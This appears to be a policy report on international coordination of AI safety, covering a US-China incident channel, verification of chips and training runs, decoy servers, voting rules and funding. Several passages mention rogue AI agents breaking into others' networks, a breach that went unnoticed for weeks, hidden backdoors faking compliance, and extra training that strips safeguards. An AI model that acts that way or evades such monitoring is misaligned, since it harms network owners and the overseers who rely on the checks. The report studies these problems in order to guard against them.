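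Restrictions on meetings affect who is invited and what is discussed. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Published information is exempt, so the risk lies mainly in closed workshops. Nervous officials often go further than the law requires. In 2013 NASA barred Chinese astronomers from a conference on planets beyond the solar system, citing a law that restricts its dealings with China. Other scientists threatened a boycott, and NASA reversed the decision because the law did not cover such meetings. If members start excluding people from technical sessions, the secretariat should ask which rule requires it and publish the answer.

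Duplicate standards take longer to appear and are harder to undo. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks, on 14 September 2026. NAAIMES had finished its guidance on evaluation two months earlier. Separate documents are normal, and these two cover different subjects. Duplicate standards become a problem when an institute can't tell whether a model that passes one country's test would pass another's.

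Trade gives governments a motive to let that happen. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, its own security standard. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies to comply. China shelved the requirement in 2004 under American pressure, and in 2006 the international standards body rejected WAPI in favour of a rival design. A federation could watch for the same thing in AI by running one openly available model through both sides' tests every year and publishing where the results disagree.

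## What rival states can safely do together

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The agreement is narrow, and most of the details are still missing.

### The American-Chinese incident channel

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The talks did not cover chip export controls. Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, described both in similar words, but wrote "AI" wherever the Americans wrote "super intelligence".

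*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither government explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. They also didn't name an office at either end. Trump did make clear that the exchange would have limits, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

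The US-China AI dialogue grew out of trade talks. China's commerce ministry counts a session during September's trade negotiations as the first dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session. This meant that officials with direct access to both leaders discussed AI, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the dialogue, and trade negotiators don't monitor computer networks around the clock.

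In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side alert the other directly. He also expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping humans in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI risks, but it doesn't mention the channel.

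Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The agreement Bessent described goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement after the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

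It is unclear whether the promised November exchange between officials took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as the 27th in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of such a meeting or announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What a hotline needs behind it

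Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was really a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. They chose text because a written message gives the reader time to think and is less likely to be mistranslated. Each side wrote in its own language. Both used Norwegian encryption machines with keys that each side made for its own messages, so neither had to show the other how its secret codes worked. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

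The hotline proved useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. American aircraft took off towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could have mistaken them for an attack on Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why.

An AI channel would need to do the same job. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that agents inside its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. The channel could reuse the 1963 hotline's text messages, constant testing and encryption that gives away no secrets. But Johnson knew what his own forces were doing, and Washington can't explain an agent it doesn't know about. OpenAI itself missed the Medicare breach for weeks.

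Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and have technical staff to run the channel. The United States has no such federal reporting requirement. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within one to four hours in most cases, but those rules mainly concern attacks on the operator's own systems. They don't clearly cover a Chinese company whose AI agent breaks into someone else's. Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, would have the two governments go on to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

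The experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo expects unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to be a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. For rival states, a better test is whether the other side could mistake the event for an attack. An American agent that accidentally enters a Chinese power company's network and breaks nothing would not meet Chan's threshold, but Chinese officials could easily interpret the intrusion as preparation for sabotage.

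A warning also has to be believable. A government could hack a rival on purpose, get caught and use the channel to blame a runaway agent. The sender should include details the recipient can check, such as the addresses and times of the agent's connections. It could also announce when it will shut the agent down, so the recipient can watch the traffic stop. This would show that the sender now controls the agent, though not that the intrusion was an accident. Such warnings would also reveal technical details, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

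Even a good communication line fails if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did when the US defence secretary called in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel between technical staff might survive a quarrel better than one between ministers, particularly if the staff exchange routine messages every week. But Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants both leaders to be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems, so the staff would need authority to wake them.

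### Rules of conduct, as at sea

A hotline helps after something has gone wrong. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 tried to stop accidents from happening. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had spent the 1960s harassing each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, told commanders how to behave:

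- Stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and use agreed signals when manoeuvring near the other side.
- Don't simulate an attack by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship.
- Warn mariners, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger them.
- Exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to review them.

Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, neither the American nor the Soviet navy gave up a ship or a weapon. Serious incidents became rarer, and the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It helped that naval officers ran the meetings, since officers on both sides wanted to avoid collisions.

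The United States and China have a weaker version. Their 1998 maritime agreement set up meetings but few rules, and in 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, killing the Chinese pilot. The two countries agreed to voluntary rules in 2014. The working group under the 1998 agreement met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreement among American officials has slowed progress.

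AI developers could agree to similar rules. They would not test an agent's hacking skills on a machine connected to the open internet, and they would give test agents an identifying mark that the owner of an invaded computer could look up. American and Chinese specialists could review the year's incidents together. These steps would not require the United States to share its lead or China to accept permanent second place.

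AI agents are harder to identify and control than warships, which have a flag and a captain. Anyone with a copy of an agent can remove its identifying mark, and thousands of companies and customers run agents outside any military command. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement also left out submerged submarines, because both navies wanted to keep them hidden. An AI agreement would have to leave out espionage in the same way, because both governments deliberately break into each other's networks and won't promise to stop. It could still cover tests and accidents.

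### Which research rivals can share

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices goes beyond warnings, and it fits poorly with Trump's refusal to open anything up. The risk depends on what the two sides share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) weighs four dangers: joint safety work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose national secrets, or give a partner access that it uses to do harm.

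| Area of research | More capable AI everywhere | Bigger gain for the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely | Avoidable if checks cover only facts that both sides know | Possible, through chip designs or site visits | A hidden backdoor could fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as incident definitions and safety standards | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Little direct harm, but states may bend standards to suit their companies |
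| Shared infrastructure, such as software and computing clusters | Possible, since most tools have many uses | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse and tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Real for techniques that draw out hidden abilities | Real for tests of weapons or hacking | Real if partners get access to models |

They consider verification methods and protocols the easier areas. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Verification checks claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, without teaching anyone how to build a better model. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find backdoors. Evaluations are harder because the techniques a good tester uses to get the most out of a model can also help developers improve it. Telling early models to "think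 step by step" improved their test scores, and developers later built the idea into their products.

Rival states have cooperated on technology more dangerous than AI when they could do so without revealing secrets. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

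The ranking is a useful guide to risk, but Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave out how much cooperation in each area would achieve. For example, rival states can safely agree on a definition of an incident, but the definition would not prevent incidents by itself. The four areas are also very broad. The researchers recognise that joint work on the statistics of testing carries little danger even though evaluations as a whole rank poorly, so a federation would do better to judge each task separately.

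### A joint test for biological weapons

Suppose American and Chinese institutes want to know whether new models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Studying this together becomes more manageable if they split the work into parts, although it looks like the worst choice on the ranking because it is an evaluation and concerns weapons.

| Part of the evaluation | Share it with a rival? | Reason |
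|---|---|---|
| Definition of dangerous help | Yes | It describes a result without showing how to reach it |
| Statistical method, including how to compare users with and without AI | Yes | It is ordinary science |
| Questions and marking scheme | No | They show which steps experts think hold an attacker back |
| Prompts that draw out the model's abilities | No | They can also defeat safeguards |
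| The model's answers | No | They may contain usable instructions |
| Overall verdict | Perhaps, as above or below an agreed line | It warns the rival but also tells it what the model can do |

Each side could write its own secret questions, test its own developers' models by the shared method and send the other only the verdict. The obvious way to cheat is to write easy questions that miss the danger. To guard against this, both institutes could first run their questions on the same publicly downloadable model and compare verdicts. If one institute judged the model harmless and the other judged it dangerous, they would know at least one test was faulty.

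They could also publish a digital fingerprint of their questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, to show that they hadn't swapped in easier ones later. Proving that they had used those questions on the secret model would take an outside witness or a secure enclave, the protected computer described earlier. A government that truthfully reports a dangerous model also tells foreign spies which one to steal, so the United States might refuse even this much.

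### Checking claims without trust

Besides a verdict, a rival might want to check three other kinds of claim, about chips, data centres and training runs.

| Claim | Means of checking it | Biggest gap | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips a country has, and where | Factory and sales records, spot checks, timed signals | Smuggled or unrecorded chips | Records are usable but incomplete; timed signals are new |
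| How large a data centre is | Satellite images, power supply, cooling equipment, visits | Capacity doesn't reveal what the computers are doing | Usable for large sites |
| What a training run involved | Saved snapshots and partial reruns | Undeclared chips | Research only |
| What a test found | A secure enclave that both sides can check | Very large models, and distrust of the chip's maker | Pilots with small models |

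A timed signal can show how far away a chip could be, because data in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in a known place within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip look more distant but can't make it look closer. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the check no longer works if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere.

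In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions and backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had either. Later that year, it developed optional location software. A feature that reassures the US government can therefore alarm China's. Enclaves have the same problem because each country would suspect the other's chips.

To check a training run, an inspector has to reconstruct part of the past. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 that works roughly like this:

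1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and gives the inspector its digital fingerprint, but not the snapshot.
2. Later, the inspector picks a few stretches of the run at random.
3. The developer produces the snapshots and training data for those stretches at a secure site.
4. The inspector repeats the stretches on trusted computers and checks that each one ends with the snapshot that the developer recorded.

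The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the training. If the developer falsified 5% of the stretches, an inspector who repeated 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954). But the method checks only the records that the developer hands over, so it would miss a second run on undeclared chips. Verifying training is therefore pointless until someone has counted the chips. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues called such hardware methods nascent and warned that they must resist physical tampering.

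Even perfect checks on training wouldn't show who has the finished model. The weights fit on a few portable drives, and nobody can prove that a copy doesn't exist. States could verify a limit on building large data centres with some confidence, but a ban on possessing a certain model would be close to unverifiable. Inspectors also need continued permission to enter, as the International Atomic Energy Agency found in Iran.

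The two countries could start with an experiment. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods. The results helped both governments agree on how to check compliance with a treaty that limited the size of underground tests and had awaited ratification since 1974. An AI version could use a small public model and a data centre in a third country. One team would train the model while secretly breaking an agreed rule, the other would try to detect the violation, and then they would swap roles. Both sides would learn which checks work without risking any secrets.

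### Sharing data before a treaty exists

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Its monitoring network works anyway, and a preparatory commission in Vienna runs it with money from the states that signed.

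More than 300 stations and laboratories worldwide monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves and test air samples for radioactive material. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the measurements and its own analysis to the signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Each government decides for itself whether a signal was a nuclear test. When North Korea carried out its first test in October 2006, the network was only partly built and the explosion was smaller than a kiloton, but more than 20 seismic stations detected it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon consistent with the test. The same data now help countries issue tsunami warnings, which gives governments a reason to pay for the network even in years without a test.

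Because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force, its commission can't send inspectors to a suspicious site. The commission also depends on host countries to send data from its monitoring stations. After an explosion at a Russian military site in August 2019, several Russian stations stopped transmitting for a time.

A federation could copy the practice of giving every member the same raw data before anyone has agreed on a treaty, but AI development is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries. The only outward signs of a training run are heat and high electricity use, and copying a model produces nothing that an outsider could detect.

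Rogue AI agents are easier to notice because they touch other people's computers. Members could set up decoy servers that look like hospitals or government offices but hold no real data, and send records of every intrusion to a shared centre. If the same agent turned up in Nairobi, Singapore and Shanghai on one night, all three governments would see the pattern without asking a developer for anything. European privacy rules would apply to many of the records. Intruders may learn to recognise decoys, and the servers would not detect a dangerous model that stays inside its owner's data centre.

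## Adding members without losing the ability to decide

Decoy servers would catch more rogue agents if fifty countries ran them instead of three. But every country that joins adds a government that must accept the rules and an office that needs trained staff.

### The arithmetic of growth

If every pair of members negotiates its own agreement, n members need n(n − 1)/2 agreements. The ten members of NAAIMES would need 45, WAICO's 29 founders would need 406, and the 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528. A common text and a secretariat remove most of that work, because each member signs one document and keeps one line open to the secretariat. But a break-in or a power cut there could cut off contact among all members at once, so they should still have one another's emergency numbers.

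Members also have to agree on the common text and on any change to it. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept it is about 60% with ten members (0.95^10), 21% with 30, and 1 in 20,000 with 193.

| Members | All accept, if each is 95% likely to | All accept, if each is 80% likely to | At least two-thirds accept, if each is 80% likely to |
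|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 88% |
| 30 | 21% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 193 | 0.005% | Practically never | Practically always |

Adding members makes unanimity harder to reach, but under these assumptions it makes a two-thirds majority easier to reach, because a few unusual refusals matter less in a large group.

Real governments follow allies, trade votes and copy their neighbours, so their decisions aren't independent. If 193 states voted as ten blocs, each 95% likely to accept, the chance of unanimity would return to 60%. But blocs make it harder to pass proposals by majority vote. In a federation of 30, eleven members that always vote together can defeat any proposal that needs two-thirds, even if the other 19 all support it. Large bodies that require unanimity do reach agreements, because negotiators rewrite proposals until the last objector gives in, but the result is often years of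 delay or a weaker text.

### Wide agreements and deep ones

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper than those that start with many, meaning that they demand more of their members. For example, eleven countries might be ranked by how much pollution each wants to allow, from least to most. If all eleven join and vote on one limit, the sixth country's preference wins because it is in the middle. If only the first five join, the third country's stricter preference wins. The group can admit the others later, once they are willing to accept stricter rules.

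Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this conclusion depends on giving every member the same limit, which many treaties don't do. In Gilligan's model, one country proposes a separate limit for each member, and bargaining continues until every invited country accepts. In one example, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the first four lowers the world total from 6 to about 3.5. A treaty among all five lowers it to about 2.2, and the first four cut more than they would without the fifth, because they get something from it in return.

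The fifth country in the model would be better off staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that one refusal stops the whole deal for that round. A government that expects the others to go ahead without it, as the United States might with an AI treaty, has no such reason to sign.

Evidence from real treaties partly supports each side. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared more than 200 global environmental treaties. Specific obligations reduced the number of countries that ratified, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Help for poorer members, such as money or technology, raised participation substantially, as did procedures for settling disputes. The sample includes only concluded treaties, so it can't show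 how many strict proposals failed in negotiation. The study also measured ratification, which is easier than compliance.

Trade allows a stricter test, because economists can estimate whether membership changed what countries did. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, studied the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In their main analysis, GATT membership raised trade between members most when there were only ten, and it had no detectable effect by around 1964, when there were about 60. The WTO's effect was strongest at its start in 1995, when it had 98 members, and had faded by the time it had about 148. A second statistical method showed the decline for the WTO but not for GATT. Growth in membership may not be the only cause, since every round of tariff cuts left less for membership to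 achieve.

Bearce and colleagues blame consensus, the practice of acting only when no member objects. Under GATT, even a country that had lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that, but any member can still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States kept doing so, and by December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case. Goldstein and Sykes argue that reliance on consensus had already helped weaken American support for the WTO.

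The best example of an agreement that gained members while tightening its rules is the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together used 82% of the main chemicals. Every UN member has since joined, and the treaty, which first required rich countries to halve their use of those chemicals, now bans them almost completely. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund, while a ban on trading the chemicals with non-members gave states a reason to join. If members can't agree on tighter limits for chemicals the treaty already covers, a two-thirds majority can impose them on everyone, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.

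AI has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals that made the ban affordable, but a federation could copy the use of separate obligations for different members. Some rules have to be identical, such as reporting deadlines, because a warning system fails if one member reports within a day and another within a month. Testing duties can differ, because a country with five frontier developers has far more to test than a country with none. If founders keep the identical rules few and short, they can admit more members without weakening those rules.

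### Deciding without everyone's consent

Majority voting avoids vetoes, but states accept it only within limits. A state that loses a vote in an international body can leave, or stay and ignore the result, whereas a province outvoted in a national parliament still has to obey the law.

International aviation can make decisions with many members because it lets states opt out openly. The governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds vote, and a state that won't follow it must tell ICAO how its practice differs, so other countries know what to expect. An AI federation could adopt testing methods in the same way. It shouldn't vote on urgent warnings, because members have to send those within hours.

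Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population, so neither the small countries nor the few largest can decide alone. The International Monetary Fund gives more votes to countries that pay in more. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the biggest decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. Weighting votes by computing power would let the United States and China do the same in an AI federation. A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's is safer. A federation could require approval from most of the countries that host frontier developers and most of those that don't, although the first group is so small that one or two governments could still stop a proposal.

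### Europe's lead regulators

Europe's data-protection regulators have tried another method, which is to put one member in charge of each case. The GDPR calls it the one-stop shop:

1. A company deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European base. This lead authority also handles complaints that people make elsewhere.
2. The lead investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object.
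3. If the lead rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by a two-thirds vote, within one month or, in complex cases, two. If it can't reach two-thirds, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks.
4. The lead issues the final decision, and must follow the Board on the disputed points.

The vote can greatly change the result. In December 2020, Ireland's regulator proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it handled their data. Other regulators objected, the Board told Ireland to reconsider, and the final fine was €225 million. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies and depends on them for jobs and tax, so critics suspected its regulator of leniency. But the regulator has issued several of the largest fines in the GDPR's history, some after the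 Board intervened.

Speed has been the bigger problem. On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, noyb, Max Schrems's organisation, complained about how Facebook and Instagram obtained consent. The Irish regulator announced its decisions in January 2023. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Agrees on GDPR Cross-Border Enforcement Reform* reports that, between May 2018 and September 2023, the regulator completed 79% of the cross-border complaints it led. It attributes delays across the system to translation, different national procedures and a lack of staff. Some of the unfinished complaints were presumably recent, so the 79% figure is weak evidence of how long a hard case takes.

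The caseload is growing. The EDPB counted 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, of which 572 led to final decisions. Mondaq gives the 2024 figures as 350 cases and 982 procedures, so procedures rose by about a third in a year. The Board issued no binding decisions on disputes in either year, perhaps because regulators now settle their differences earlier, or because they avoid starting disputes.

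The EU has responded with a new regulation that applies from 2 April 2027. It standardizes the conditions for accepting a complaint and gives both sides the right to see preliminary findings and respond. eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* reports a limit of 15 months for ordinary investigations and 12 for simpler ones. Complex cases can take up to 12 months more, according to Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*. Regulators will also share an electronic case file, which the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement* describes as an extra source of information for anyone who wants to object to a draft. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains that differences between national procedures had hindered the system from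 the start. A federation could avoid this problem by agreeing on deadlines, forms and hearing rights before its first case.

Even 15 months would be far too slow for a dangerous AI model. The GDPR's emergency procedure is a better guide. Any affected regulator can act on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead regulator. It can also ask the Board for an urgent decision, which the Board makes by simple majority within two weeks. In July 2023 Norway, which takes part in the system without belonging to the EU, ordered Meta to stop targeting advertisements at Norwegians based on their behaviour. That October, the Board told Ireland to extend the ban to every participating country.

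The one-stop shop also depends on the company having a base in Europe. In March 2023 Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI had no European office at the time, so it had no lead authority and each regulator had to handle the company separately. Most countries in a global federation would be in Italy's position with most frontier developers.

Copying the European rule exactly would make the American institute the lead for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a Chinese one the lead for Alibaba and Moonshot. Nobody could overrule either institute, because the Board's power to do so depends on EU law and courts, which a federation wouldn't have. A federation would do better to choose a lead for each joint test based on which institute has the access and expertise. Other members would have a few days to comment on the lead's draft, and each would keep its power to restrict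 the model at home.

### Regional groups and grades of membership

Regional groups reduce the number of parties that have to negotiate. The EU's seat in NAAIMES represents all 27 of its countries, and only France also has its own. Southeast Asia could do something similar through the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia promoted when it chaired ASEAN in 2025. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued for the network at a panel in New Delhi. He wanted a permanent institution so that work on AI risks would survive changes of government, and he warned against standards that are strong only on paper.

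Grouping countries doesn't help if each group also needs unanimity. Ten groups covering 193 states would still need all 193 to accept, and the probability of agreement would still be about 1 in 20,000. ASEAN normally works by consensus, so a regional seat could move the veto from the federation to the region, where outsiders can't see who used it. The International Monetary Fund's board is one example of how to avoid this. Its 25 directors act for 191 countries, and a director who represents several of them can cast their combined votes even when they disagree.

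Graded membership lets countries join before they qualify for full rights. The Antarctic Treaty has nearly 60 parties, but only 29 can vote. The twelve original signatories can always vote, and other states earn the right by doing substantial research in Antarctica. The test is sensible, but the existing voters must agree unanimously that a country has passed it. In 2024 they failed to agree on applications from Canada and Belarus. An AI federation should publish its conditions and let a two-thirds vote confirm that a candidate meets them, so that no single rival can block it for political reasons.

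| Grade | What the country must have | What it gets | Where it votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact member | Someone who answers warnings day and night | Urgent warnings, public guidance and training | Choice of a shared representative |
| Testing member | A team that can repeat the federation's tests | Testing software and results it helps to produce | Testing methods |
| Full member | Legal power to make developers hand over information | Confidential reports, if it can protect them | Reporting rules, budget and admissions |

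Countries that host no AI developer would mostly enter at the lowest level of membership and could remain there permanently, even though they may suffer as much as anyone from an accident. They should therefore have a representative in discussions of the reporting rules, and the federation should pay for the training they need to move up.

### Who can run the tests

Many governments have created an AI office without giving it the means to test a frontier model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Such a study would miss secret programmes, and published plans may look better than they are.

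Four out of five governance bodies in Schwab and colleagues' sample had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers, but requiring developers to submit test results achieves little if nobody in the country can evaluate them. NAAIMES has one African member and none from Latin America or South Asia.

A small team costs less than governments may expect. Britain's AISI has advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Fifteen people at an average of £100,000 would cost £1.5 million a year, or about £2 million with pensions and payroll taxes. If computing, secure rooms and outside specialists cost another £2 million, the total would be about £4 million. This estimate is rough, and tests of weapons knowledge or long-running agents could cost much more. The American institute's allocation of about $10 million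 would pay for roughly two such teams.

Giving each of the UN's 193 members its own team would cost about £770 million a year, if enough qualified people existed. Ten regional teams, each three times as large, would cost £120 million. Regional teams also suit countries that need an expert opinion only a few times a year, though members would have to agree beforehand on whose request comes first.

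Sangbu Kim, a vice president of the World Bank, suggested at the New Delhi panel that developing countries could work with technology companies' red-teaming specialists. That would give these countries good training quickly. But a government that relied on a developer's staff to judge the developer's model wouldn't have an independent test.

### What nuclear inspectors manage on their budget

The IAEA provides a comparison for the cost of inspection. In the early 2020s its safeguards work had a regular budget of about €150 million a year and roughly 300 inspectors to cover some 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That is around €115,000 per site and more than four sites per inspector. Inspectors made about 3,000 visits a year and spent about 14,000 days in the field, an average of 11 days per site, though a large reprocessing plant takes far more time than a university laboratory.

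The agency copes by using cameras, seals and sensors between visits, and by sharing the work with regional inspectorates in the EU and in Argentina and Brazil. Governments also lend it experts and laboratories. Its regular budget has grown slowly for decades while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has kept rising, so inspectors have had to be more selective.

An AI inspectorate might have fewer large data centres to visit than a nuclear inspectorate has sites, but it couldn't save work in the same way. A seal on a container of uranium shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit. Nothing comparable shows that a model still behaves as it did when it was last tested, because its developer can retrain it or connect it to new tools within days. Test results therefore go out of date much faster than an inventory of uranium, and the work would increase further as the number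 of models and reports grew.

### Who pays, and what they get for it

A country benefits from safety research whether or not it helped pay for it, so each country has a reason to let others pay. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues expect this free-riding to leave safety underfunded. They also describe an exception, in which a few states gain so much that they pay even if nobody else does.

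Suppose a testing programme costs 80 and prevents damage worth 100 to the United States and 5 to each of fifty smaller countries. The United States would gain 20 by paying for all of it. If its own benefit were only 60, it would refuse to pay alone, even though the programme would be worth 310 to the world. The smaller countries could then make the programme worthwhile for the United States by contributing 1 each, which would cut the American share to 30.

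Relying on a single rich funder is the quickest way to start, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that great powers may set standards that mainly serve themselves. Long before a funder leaves, a secretariat that depends on it may hire the funder's nationals, study the risks the funder cares about, or delay a report that would embarrass the funder's companies.

The World Health Organization's members gradually let it become dependent on donors. By 2020, compulsory dues covered less than a fifth of its budget, and donors had tied most of the remaining money to purposes they chose. In 2022 the members agreed to raise dues in stages until they covered half of the core budget. Charging developers would also raise money, but it would make the federation depend on the companies it tests. The European Medicines Agency gets about 90% of its income from fees, mostly paid by the companies whose drugs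 it assesses. A levy that every large developer must pay, whatever its test results, would be safer than a testing fee, because a company could take its fee to a more lenient tester.

Compulsory dues based on national income would be steadier than gifts, but the federation would still depend on large funders. Under the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. A federation that used this scale for a budget of £100 million would get about £42 million from the two of them, and could lose about a fifth of its income if either left. Capping each country's share at 10% would halve that loss. The other members would then pay £80 million instead of £58 million, an increase of 38%, and would probably ask for more control over how the federation spends the money.

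## Handling more reports, models and agents

A federation would have more to do every year, even with steady funding and no new members, because developers keep releasing models and their customers keep giving agents more work.

### How much there is to watch

Frontier model releases are the easiest part of this workload to track. Between 7 April and 7 May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone announced four models they described as skilled at cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). An institute that spent six weeks testing each model would have had four tests running at once.

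Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are far more numerous. Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, passed two million models in 2025. Most are modified copies of a much smaller number of originals, so a federation could test the originals and a sample of the copies. The copies need testing too, because a few hours of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

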